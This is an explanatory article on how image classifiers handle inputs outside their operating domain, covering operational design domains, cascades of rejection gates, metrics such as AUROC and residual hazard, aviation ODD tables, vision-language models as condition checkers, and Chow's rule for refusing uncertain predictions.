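# Vision classifiers in the open world: narrowing the operational design domain and handling the different inputs that fall outside it

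## What a classifier's operating domain is, and what can fall outside it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it works best on new pictures that resemble them. Once the pictures come from a public app, a clinic's upload form or a camera in a field, the classifier's operators no longer control which ones it receives. They can write down the conditions under which it may be used, and filter out pictures that don't meet them.

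Suppose users send a classifier for fifty dog breeds pictures of a handwritten digit, a car, a wolf, a badly blurred spaniel, and a dog of a breed outside the fifty. The classifier labels each picture as one of the fifty breeds, possibly with high confidence. This example is adapted from *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026).

The cause lies in the last step of the computation. The network produces one score per breed. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives percentages that add up to 100. The program returns the breed with the largest percentage. If there were only three breeds, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, softmax would give the first about 95%. It would still give that breed about 95% if every score were ten lower, because softmax depends only on the differences between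 scores. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes softmax as a measure of how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, so an unknown object can get a high score for whichever known class it resembles most. Engineers call such a classifier closed-set because it has no "none of these" option and assumes that every input belongs to a class on its list.

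*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that refusing to answer whenever the top percentage is low helps somewhat, but leaves the classifier open to "fooling" images, which score highly for a class they look nothing like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the approach has a deeper problem, because a low percentage shows that the model cannot distinguish between known labels, not that the picture falls outside all of them. A husky that looks much like a malamute may get a low percentage although both breeds are on the list. An aeroplane sent to a cat-or-dog classifier may get a high one if it has the features that separate cats from dogs.

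### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

Whether a picture is "outside" depends on what it is outside of, and there are three candidates.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where standards define it by conditions such as weather, geography and time of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the ODD as a subset of everything the vehicle could encounter, specified by statements about attributes. For the dog classifier, the statements might be that each picture is a colour photograph of one dog, in focus and taken by daylight.

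*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that a written ODD can only coarsely describe the pixels a model receives, because the combinations of texture, colour and light are practically infinite. It also notes that many training sets contain no electric scooter riders, so a detector would generally label them as pedestrians, and that nobody drafting the specification had foreseen them either.

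In-distribution pictures resemble the data on which developers trained the model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures differ from that data in content or appearance. The boundary between the two is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They see no principled way to decide at which step the pictures stopped being in-distribution. On a strict reading, they say, only the training images themselves are in-distribution beyond doubt.

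Guérin and colleagues prefer to ask where the model is right. They define the model scope as the set of inputs on which a given model gives the correct answer. Unlike the training distribution, it has a sharp edge, and it belongs to one particular model: retrain the network and the scope moves. It is also impossible to map in full, since that would take the correct label of every possible picture. (The vocabulary has not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model relies, whether or not its answer is right.)

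The model scope includes some images from outside the training distribution and excludes some from inside it. For example, a model may correctly classify a brightened picture of a cat even though the picture is OOD, and it may misclassify an ordinary, well-lit one. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They knew which test images were OOD, so they could reject exactly those and count the errors that remained. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of the 18 trials. With altered or maliciously modified images, it did worse and also rejected correct answers. The percentage depends on the mix of images in the test. If OOD images were rarer, errors on familiar images would make up a larger share of all errors, and the detector would miss a larger share of them.

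The ODD and the training distribution need not match either. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a published set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the range of aircraft positions and angles in a written ODD for landing. Only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside, and they removed the rest before training. Their diagram shows the in-distribution region within the ODD, as it would be if developers gathered data to fit a specification, but they note that in theory the two are unrelated.

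Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, offer the most useful picture of how all this fits together. Imagine a large region W, everything the system could possibly meet. Inside it lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, and M itself has holes, which they label B. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe:

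- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The developers never undertook to handle it.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images may lie inside C but outside M, because the data were too thin for the model to learn it.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because of the way developers tuned its training lies in one of the holes, B.

A car driving past the rare sign is well within its specification and will pass any check of the written conditions (right continent, acceptable weather), but its detector may still misread the sign. Such an input is inside the ODD but OOD for the model. Hodge and colleagues also count the unlearned sign in B as OOD for the model. By the definitions above, it is better described as in-distribution but outside the model scope. The distinction matters in practice because, if the training set holds plenty of pictures of that sign, comparing a new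 picture with the training data will not reveal the problem.

For the dog classifier, whether an unknown breed falls inside the ODD depends on how the specification is worded. If it says "dogs", the unlisted breed is inside the ODD but OOD for the model, like the rare sign. If it says "dogs of these fifty breeds", the same photograph is outside the ODD as well. The second wording may be less safe than it looks, because users would have to know a dog's breed to follow it, and those who do have little need of the app.

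### The kinds of outside input

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues sort inputs outside the operating domain into malicious, accidental, degraded and novel-class images. They argue that a system should distinguish these types because they need different responses, as the five pictures illustrate.

Whoever sent the digit or the car probably chose the wrong file. The app should refuse the picture and say that it does not seem to show a dog. The person who sent the wolf may have misunderstood what the app is for. The app should refuse that picture too, but it should also explain what it covers so that the person doesn't send another unsupported animal, such as a fox.

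The blurred spaniel is a degraded image. Its breed is on the list, and the app could probably identify it from a sharper picture, so the app should ask for a new photograph. That only works while the dog is still there. In a clinic, the patient may have gone home, so a person may have to review the image instead.

The unlisted breed is a novel class, so a second photograph would not help. Someone who knows dogs can name the breed, and the picture is worth keeping because, once developers have enough like it, they can label them and retrain the model with an additional class. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues connect this step with active learning, in which a system selects the examples that people should label next.

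None of the five is plainly malicious. Malicious inputs include adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong but the model fails with high confidence. The system should refuse such images and keep them away from any routine that adds rejected images to the training set. The category is hard to apply because it depends on the sender's intention, which is rarely clear from the image. For example, a user could send the same picture of a car by mistake or to see what happens.

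A second classification sorts inputs by how they differ from the training data, regardless of intentions. Under covariate shift, the look of the images changes while the classes stay the same. Under semantic shift, the content changes, typically because a new class appears. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines both in terms of probability, with *x* as the image and *y* as its label. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*x*), differs between training and use, but the chance of each label given the image, P(*y* | *x*), does not. In semantic shift, P(*y* | *x*) itself differs. The paper's example of covariate shift is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, given to a model trained only on dogs on grass. Its example of semantic shift is a fox, which looks rather like a dog but is a different animal.

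Covariate shift and semantic shift also have different causes. Hodge and colleagues trace covariate shift to causes such as a faulty camera, unexpectedly heavy fog, or a car built for American roads being driven in Britain. Semantic shift often occurs because some classes were too rare, expensive or dangerous to photograph during development.

The distinction matters because an input under covariate shift still has a correct label on the model's list. The dog in a raincoat is still a dog, and a better model would classify it correctly, but no model can correctly name a breed missing from its list. Tamang and colleagues therefore want models to cope with changed appearance and reject changed content. Some researchers define OOD to match this preference. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still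 among the labels. Safety engineers such as Dario and colleagues call it OOD. Rejecting the blurry dog is therefore an error under one convention and correct under the other, so it is worth checking which convention each published score uses before comparing them.

Researchers also grade inputs outside the domain by their distance from the training data. Far-OOD inputs are unlike the training data, and near-OOD inputs resemble it but belong to no known class. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Zhang and colleagues use digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD, and photographs of other objects as near-OOD. For the dog classifier, the digit is far and the unlisted breed is near. The car falls somewhere between, because it is a normal colour photograph but doesn't show a dog. For ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to judge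 distance by meaning. They grouped the outside datasets by how hard they were to detect instead, so the claim that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is partly true by definition on ImageNet.

### What "narrowing" can mean

Writers on this subject speak of narrowing a system's domain, and they mean at least three different things by it.

One way to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) is to restrict its written definition at design time. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual case, in which a model fails its verification tests and the developers must either gather more data or redefine the requirements. If a dog classifier cannot handle puppies, its developers may write "adult dogs only" into the specification. This narrows what they promise users until someone revises the document.

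The ODD can also shrink while the system is running. For automated vehicles, Colwell and colleagues proposed a "Restricted Operational Domain", a subset of the ODD that applies when a subsystem has degraded. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises the idea as letting the vehicle keep driving, and perhaps finish its trip, with fewer capabilities. Similarly, if the lamp on a fixed kennel camera fails, a dog classifier could accept only daytime pictures until someone replaces the lamp.

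The remaining sense concerns the inputs, and leaves the specification exactly as it was. A gate is a filter that passes an input on or rejects it. A cascade is a sequence of gates, all of which an input must pass before the system answers. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe their cascade as "progressively narrowing down the scope of relevant inputs". For dogs, the gates would ask in turn whether the picture is an ordinary colour photograph, whether it shows an animal, whether the animal is a canine, whether the canine is a dog, and whether the dog belongs to a known breed. The digit drops out at the start, the car at the animal gate, the wolf near the end and the unlisted breed at the last gate. The blurred spaniel has no gate of its own in this sequence and could fail at several of them. (The authors built a four-gate version for MonuMAI, a public app that names the architectural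 styles of monuments.)

The gates in a cascade reduce the set of pictures still under consideration. They don't change the classifier's domain, which covers the same fifty breeds under the same conditions with or without them. A cascade can enforce a domain, but somebody has to specify that domain separately.

### Gates, thresholds and counts

Most gates give each picture a score, which is higher the more foreign the picture looks, and reject pictures whose score reaches a threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a single gate stands in front of the dog classifier and 1,000 pictures arrive.

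| | Gate rejects | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outsider (no known breed) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Known breed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of outsiders that the gate rejects (95 of 100, or 95%). Precision is the share of rejections that are outsiders (95 of 185, or about 51%). The false-positive rate is the share of known-breed pictures that the gate rejects (90 of 900, or 10%). Coverage is the share of all pictures that get an answer (815 of 1,000, or 81.5%).

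Precision depends heavily on the OOD share, the fraction of incoming pictures that are outsiders. Here it is 10%. If it falls to 1%, with 100 outsiders among 10,000 pictures, the same gate still rejects 95 outsiders but now also rejects 990 known-breed pictures. Precision drops to about 9%, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. A gate may therefore perform well on a test set that is half outsiders, yet most of the pictures it rejects in service may come from legitimate users.

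A stricter threshold catches more outsiders but also rejects more known-breed pictures. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC, the area under that curve, summarizes it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outsider gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known-breed picture. A perfect gate has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common distance-based detector could identify dogs as outsiders. Its AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the detector had almost no information for telling them apart.

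AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, usually written FPR@95, instead uses the single threshold at which the gate catches 95% of outsiders, and measures the share of good pictures rejected there. In the table, that share is 10%. The abbreviation is also used the other way round. Zhang and colleagues treat outsiders as the "positive" class, as the table does, but the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treated known classes as positive. Its FPR@95 is therefore the share of outsiders that pass when 95% of good pictures pass. To compute it for the dog classifier, an operator would have to loosen the gate until 855 of the 900 known-breed pictures passed, then count the outsiders that also passed. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

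All these measures test how well the gate separates outsiders from insiders, and none depends on whether the classifier would have been right. Dario and colleagues use two that do. Residual hazard is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and no monitor rejects. Availability cost is the share of all inputs that the model would have got right but a monitor rejects. Suppose the classifier names the wrong breed for 40 of the 810 known-breed pictures that pass. It also gets the five outsiders that pass wrong, since it cannot name them correctly, so there are 45 errors in 1,000 inputs and the residual hazard is 4.5%. If it would have been right about 70 of the 90 known-breed pictures that were rejected, the availability cost is 7%. Even an OOD gate that caught every outsider would leave 40 of the 45 errors, because those are on dogs of known breeds.

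## Written specifications: how a domain is stated, restricted and checked

A specification can be as short as "colour photographs of one dog, in focus and taken in daylight". Makers of cars and aircraft write far longer ones, because regulators want to know where an automated system may operate before they approve it. Much of their work carries over to image classifiers. Conditions such as "daylight" are hard to check automatically, because a person recognises them at once but a program cannot read them directly from the file.

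### From driving automation to aviation

The standard definition of the ODD comes from J3016, the taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the operational conditions under which designers intend an autonomous system to function safely. J3016 also grades automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 vehicle drives itself only within a limited ODD, a restriction that level 5 removes.

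The definition doesn't specify how to write the conditions down. A later standard, ISO 34503 (2023), supplies a vocabulary arranged as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers fixed features, such as road types and permanent signs. Environment covers conditions such as weather and light. Dynamic elements include other road users and the vehicle itself. The same branches would suit the dog classifier, with the background as scenery, the light as environment and the dog as the dynamic element.

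A car maker's ODD also sets out how an automated vehicle should behave. According to Ünal and colleagues, the vehicle should drive itself only inside its declared domain. Outside it, for example on an unmarked road where nobody can vouch for its performance, the vehicle should refuse to engage automated driving or promptly begin a safe fallback manoeuvre.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) borrows the idea of an ODD for aviation and splits it in two. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and reserves "ODD" for the conditions of the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the trained model. A car engineer's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's OD, while EASA's ODD is a more detailed, model-level document. EASA adds this document because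 it considers a system-level description too coarse to guide the people who collect training data.

For the dog app, the system-level domain might be "a phone user photographs one dog by daylight". The model receives an image that the app has already cropped, shrunk to perhaps 224 by 224 pixels and compressed, so a model-level ODD would also have to cover the crop, size and compression.

None of this binds aircraft makers yet, and the Concept Paper is explicitly provisional guidance. The first formal draft of rules is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA's page for the draft presents as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. The draft is generic, and a second NPA will link it to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating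 the Runway*. In November 2025, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for that second draft. On 10 September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

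### A domain as a table

EASA sets objectives for an ODD without prescribing how to meet them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, offer a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center. They adapted the table format of ISO 34503 and tried it on PyCASX, a program that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The program uses neural networks to compress very large tables of precalculated advice. One network handles vertical manoeuvres, and this is a row from its ODD:

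| Top-level attribute | Sub-attribute | Qualifier | Attribute | Value | Unit | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic elements | Intruder | Include | Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 | ft/min | – | ADS-B |

The row commits the developers to a network that works whenever the other aircraft, the "intruder", climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute. The figure comes from ADS-B, the radio signal by which aircraft broadcast their position, speed and altitude. "Include" means the network must work under this condition in every combination with the other included rows. "Exclude" would mean that nobody may operate the system under that condition, or that someone must switch it off. For example, the system-level table for PyCASX excludes all adverse weather.

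The distribution column is meant to record how often each value occurs. Developers estimate how well a model will do on new data by assuming that the new data follow the same distribution as the training data, which they cannot check from a range alone. If nearly all the training encounters involved level flight, steeply climbing aircraft could be within the range and still be unlike most of the training data. Werner and colleagues have so far filled in the column only for constants, because developers can determine the distributions of varying attributes only after collecting the data. They nevertheless criticise an earlier ODD for a similar system, from the European research project MLEAP, for having no distributions.

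Developers derive the model's domain from the system's, a step Werner and colleagues call attribute projection. The system-level table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft. Each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers at most the next 60 seconds, so two aircraft on course to meet within that time can be at most 10,000 feet apart in height. The model-level table therefore lists relative altitudes from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. Developers may also deliberately make the model's domain wider than the system's, since training on a broader range of data can make a model more stable. For example, the makers of the dog app could train on pictures taken at dusk and still promise answers only for daylight.

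The format has two weaknesses that would also affect an image classifier. The first is that, by convention, unlisted attributes are assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers must then validate that assumption. MLEAP's table does not list the type of aircraft, so it admits helicopters, and an operator who monitored only the listed attributes would never notice one. Abrecht and colleagues describe the same kind of omission in driving datasets, which lacked electric scooter riders.

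The other weakness is that the table cannot express conditions that depend on each other or on time. Suppose the dog classifier handles puppies well outdoors but badly indoors. If one row includes puppies and another includes indoor pictures, the table allows indoor puppies. The operators would have to exclude all puppies, exclude all indoor pictures, or accept the errors. Werner and colleagues suggest translating the table into a formal language, which could express more. Software could also check the translation for contradictions, but translating would add a step that fewer people would understand.

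To show that the method works, they compared their results with eleven requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and judged that the results met eight fully and three partly. This is a self-assessment on one system, PyCASX, which is an easy case in an important respect because its inputs are already numbers with units.

### Why a picture resists a range

ADS-B provides an aircraft's vertical rate directly, but none of the 150,528 brightness values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image directly measures daylight. In the dog classifier's table, the row might read "Environment, Illumination, Include, Light, Daylight", with nothing under "Unit" or "Source". Average brightness is a poor substitute, because a black Labrador that fills the frame at noon can make a darker picture than a white poodle under a lamp. "A monument", the condition on which an app like MonuMAI depends, is even harder to check.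 No property of the pixels separates a monument from an ordinary old building, and people may disagree about which is which.

Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that exhaustive tests of a requirement stated in terms of meaning are hardly possible, though partial tests still provide useful information. They compare an image model with a machine part whose inputs are a few forces and torques. Engineers can test the part on a grid of values, and physics gives them good reason to expect similar behaviour in between. An image model's input can have a million dimensions, the training examples cover that space extremely thinly, and tiny changes to the input can alter the output. Developers can therefore hardly tell whether a new picture lies between the tested ones or beyond them.

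Operators can make such a requirement checkable in several ways, which suit different conditions.

The easiest check uses an image's metadata. A phone usually stores the time, place, exposure and use of flash with each photograph. A program can calculate the height of the sun from the time and place, so "daylight" can become "sun at least 6 degrees above the horizon", which has a range, a unit and a source. Dario and colleagues could compare runway images with a written ODD because they knew the aircraft's position for each image. Metadata are less reliable for photographs uploaded by the public. Many messaging services strip them, a screenshot carries the time of the screenshot, and a photograph of a dog taken in a cellar at noon would pass the daylight check despite the lack of daylight. A program also cannot tell from metadata whether the picture contains a dog.

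Other conditions translate into measurable properties of the image, such as resolution, sharpness or the share of overexposed pixels. A program computes these from the pixels, so they are available for every upload. Conditions about distance and size can take this form too. A dog *h* metres tall at a distance of *d* metres appears about *f* × *h* / *d* pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With *f* = 3,000, a half-metre dog at 10 metres is 150 pixels tall, so "no farther than 10 metres" could become "at least 150 pixels tall". A Great Dane 0.8 metres tall would meet the pixel condition at 16 metres, which does no harm if what the classifier needs is pixels. (Checking the condition does require a program that can find the dog.)

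The measured value still needs a limit, which an operator can set from the model's performance. In the brightening test by Guérin and colleagues, for instance, an operator who needs 80% accuracy could set the limit at the first brightening step, where accuracy was still just above 80%. That limit would apply only to that model, so the operator would have to measure it again after retraining.

Neither metadata nor pixel measurements help much in specifying "a monument". The operators can instead state the boundary in words and compile a file of borderline cases. The file might contain a roofless Gothic ruin, a 1920s bank with Gothic arches, a cathedral behind scaffolding, a museum's scale model and a photograph of a postcard. Someone who knows architecture rules each one in or out and writes down why. Sicking and colleagues similarly recommend testing uncertainty estimates on data chosen with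 a focus on the transition to unfamiliar or safety-critical situations.

Compiling the file also tests the definition's wording. If two experts rule separately on 100 cases and disagree on 20, the definition is too loose, and a gate trained on their labels will reproduce that inconsistency. Once the experts agree on the rulings, the same pictures can serve as a test set for the gates. However, the file contains only cases that somebody thought of, and a person or another model still has to classify new pictures.

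A specification can also set a requirement for the result without describing the inputs. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory in which a model inspects products and passes uncertain cases to a human inspector. The requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect. Nobody has to define a "normal" picture of a product, but to show with 95% confidence that the requirement is met, inspectors would have to recheck about 30,000 outgoing products and find no defects. The result would hold only while the factory's products and cameras stayed the same. Users of a public app also could not tell from such a requirement which pictures to send.

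A specification for a public image classifier will probably need metadata or pixel measurements for the conditions under which people take the picture, and a definition with borderline cases for what the picture shows. It helps to record in the source column which method applies to each row, because nobody can check a condition that has no method.

### Restricting a domain before and during use

Developers who know where a system performs badly can remove those conditions from its domain. For automated driving, Ünal and colleagues cite the principle that a system's road network should exclude roads whose conditions exceed its capabilities. A fleet operator can enforce this by not sending cars to those roads, but the operator of a public classifier cannot control what people upload, so excluding a condition from the domain does not keep out images that show it.

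Suppose the developers of the dog classifier test it on 2,000 pictures. It gets 80 of 1,600 daylight pictures wrong (5%) and 100 of 400 lamplit ones (25%), for a total of 180 errors, or 9% of all inputs. They rewrite the specification to exclude lamplight. If a gate then rejected every lamplit picture and no others, the residual hazard would fall from 9% to 4%. The gate would also reject 300 pictures that the classifier would have gotten right, a 15% loss of availability. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in a clinic but not in an app that people use for fun. Without a gate, users who never read the specification will keep sending lamplit pictures, and the residual hazard will stay at 9%.

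When developers divide 2,000 test pictures by dozens of attributes, some small groups will have poor results by chance alone. If the developers exclude those groups and report the error rate on the remaining pictures, the improvement will look larger than it is. They should confirm the weakness on new pictures before they change the specification.

Restriction at run time, as in the Restricted Operational Domain of Colwell and colleagues (2018), responds to changes in the system itself. The vehicle stores a representation of its ODD and reduces it when a component degrades. If its surroundings are still within the reduced ODD, it keeps driving; otherwise it performs a safe fallback manoeuvre. A vehicle specified for daylight leaves its ODD when night falls, but the ODD itself does not change.

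An image classifier could work in the same way. Say an animal shelter has a fixed camera that photographs dogs from 1 to 8 metres away, and the classifier's ODD includes that whole range. The autofocus motor then jams with the lens focused at 3 metres. The developers have already tested this fault and know that pictures remain sharp enough from 2 to 5 metres. The system detects the jam and replaces "1 to 8 metres" with "2 to 5 metres" in the ODD. It uses a distance sensor beside the camera to apply the new limit, so the classifier still answers for a dog at 4 metres, but a picture of a dog at 7 metres goes to a member of staff. The system restores the original range after the motor is repaired.

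The scheme works only if the system detects the fault, earlier tests have established how far the domain should shrink, and the system can measure the restricted attribute for each input. If the jam went undetected, the classifier would keep classifying blurred dogs at 7 metres, because its specification would still include that distance. Ten components that can each fail on their own give 1,023 possible combinations of one or more faults to test, so developers would have to group these combinations and choose a cautious domain for each group. The shelter's restriction works only because distance is easy to measure. If a fault made the classifier unreliable on wet dogs, the system would need some way to recognise a wet dog.

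### Using a second model to check the conditions

A vision-language model might recognise the conditions. It takes an image and written instructions and answers in text, so operators can describe a new condition in words without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. Ünal and colleagues, several of whom work at Volkswagen, tested whether such models could act as "ODD sensors" for driving.

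They chose 232 concepts, based partly on ISO 34503, and collected ten photographs of each, 2,320 in all. The concepts were 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" (properties of the surroundings that can cause trouble, such as a sign that is hard to read), 27 traffic signs and 12 weather conditions. They labelled each photograph only with its most prominent concept, so they could measure recall but not false alarms. If a model also reported rain in a photograph labelled "roundabout", for example, they could not tell whether it was right.

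The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when it received all 232 concepts in one list. Recall rose to 0.59 when the researchers split the task among five prompts, with the model acting as an expert on one category in each, and to 0.73 when they added detailed reasoning steps to each role. This last version used about 24,500 tokens (word fragments) of instructions per picture, compared with about 1,400 for the plain list, and the model had to process each picture five times.

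Asking the questions in sequence could lower recall. When the model first identified the type of road and then considered only the concepts that fitted that type, recall fell to 0.22, about half that of the plain list. Ünal and colleagues attribute the drop to early mistakes that carried over into later steps. A different sequence, in which the model read the signs first and then used its earlier findings to assess markings, scenery and weather, reached 0.68, still below the 0.73 of the five separate experts.

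They then gave the best prompt to four models, with the following recall:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Molmo-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
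| All categories | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The weakest category is road markings for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, weather for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trigger conditions for Molmo-72B, which missed about three-quarters of them. Small differences mean little, especially for weather, which has only 120 pictures across twelve concepts. Ünal and colleagues suggest that operators who care most about bad weather may prefer GPT-4o to Gemini, but the gap of three percentage points is only about four pictures. They also chose the prompt using the same pictures they used for the comparison, which may have inflated the results. GPT-4o should have gained most from this, but Gemini did just as well, so the effect is probably modest.

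To measure false alarms, Ünal and colleagues used Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street scenes in which people have marked the position of each object. All four models had a recall above 0.9 on it. Precision ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.46 for Molmo, with Gemini at 0.71, so more than half of what Molmo reported was wrong. Ünal and colleagues warn against taking the high recall as a sign that the models are ready, because the collection has fewer and coarser categories, such as roads and buildings, which are common in training data. They add that a false alarm can itself be dangerous if it makes a car disengage in dense traffic.

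They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone check on board a vehicle, since more than a quarter of the relevant conditions would go unnoticed. They see more promise in offline work, such as auditing a route in advance, where people can catch some of the misses. For the dog app, a gate with similar recall would pass about 27 of every 100 pictures that broke a condition. It is unclear how well the gate would recognise daylight, because most of the study's photographs were taken in the daytime.

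At least three of the four models are no longer current. OpenAI announced its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Later that month, 9to5Google reported that Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model. Axios had reported in April that Meta had introduced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. Newer models may well recognise more of the 232 concepts, but even with higher recall, their false alarms on the same fine-grained conditions would still need to be measured, which the study could not do.

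### What a specification is evidence of

A written domain is good evidence of what the operators undertook to do. If someone complains that the dog app misnamed a spaniel photographed by lamplight, the specification shows whether the operators ever claimed to cover lamplight. An auditor can also compare the training pictures with each row of the specification, and may find only eleven photographs of snow behind a claim to cover "any weather". In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions for aviation authorities to ask applicants, and one is "What should the system not be used for?" Applicants can answer this convincingly only with a document written in advance.

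Operators have to check the pictures arriving today to know whether they meet the conditions in a written specification. EASA's list has a separate question about how operators detect misuse and changes in the data after deployment, which also requires checking the inputs. The shelter can check distance because it owns the camera and the sensor. The dog app has only the pixels, whatever metadata survive the upload, and any gates its developers build to check them.

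## Theory: what a sequence of gates does to errors

Every gate in the dog app will sometimes refuse a good picture and sometimes pass a bad one. With several gates in a row, these errors combine, and the total can differ a good deal from what you would expect from testing each gate separately. This section starts with a single decision to refuse.

### When refusing costs less than answering

Suppose for now that the app receives only pictures of known breeds. Its operators assign a penalty of 10 points to a wrong breed, to reflect users' annoyance, 2 points to a refusal, and none to a correct answer. If the classifier's top breed is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − *p*). That is less than 2 whenever *p* is above 0.8, so the app should answer above 80% and refuse below it. This follows Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the expected penalty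 for an error is below the penalty for refusing.

The rule depends on the real chance that the classifier is right. If the classifier reports 85% on pictures that it gets right only 70% of the time, the app will answer when it should refuse. The rule also assumes that the correct answer is one of the known breeds, which is false for outsiders.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best rule for a stream that contains both hard pictures of known classes and OOD inputs. In the dog app's terms, let *q* be the chance that a particular picture is an outsider, and let naming a breed for an outsider also cost 10. Refusing an outsider costs nothing. Answering then costs 10 × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *q* on average, and refusing costs 2 × (1 − *q*). Dividing both by (1 − *q*) gives the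 rule:

refuse when 10 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *q* / (1 − *q*) > 2

The left side adds the risk of confusing two known breeds to the risk that the picture shows no known breed at all. Either can justify a refusal, and a moderate amount of both can too:

| Chance that the top breed is right, if the breed is known | Refuse if the chance of an outsider exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 13.0% |
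| 85% | 4.8% |
| below 80% | refuse in any case |

The odds *q* / (1 − *q*) are the product of two factors. The first is the odds that any incoming picture is an outsider, which depend only on the OOD share. The second is the ratio of how common a picture like this one is among outsiders to how common it is among known breeds. The best rule therefore changes with the OOD share, even if the classifier and the costs stay the same.

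A gate that uses only the classifier's confidence leaves out *q*. Suppose an expert judges a photograph 90% likely to show an unlisted breed, 9.5% likely to show a beagle and 0.5% likely to show a harrier. A classifier trained only on the listed breeds has no label for an unlisted one. At best it rescales the remaining 10% to add up to 100%, which gives "beagle" 95%. It would give the same 95% to a photograph that the expert judged 95% beagle and 5% harrier, so no confidence threshold can refuse the first photograph and accept the second.

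Narasimhan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one class is missing from training, the best rule refuses pictures whose confidence is *above* a limit that varies from picture to picture, because the rescaling inflates confidence most where the missing class is most likely. The usual practice is to refuse pictures whose confidence is below a fixed limit, and they show that any fixed limit disagrees with the best rule in some cases.

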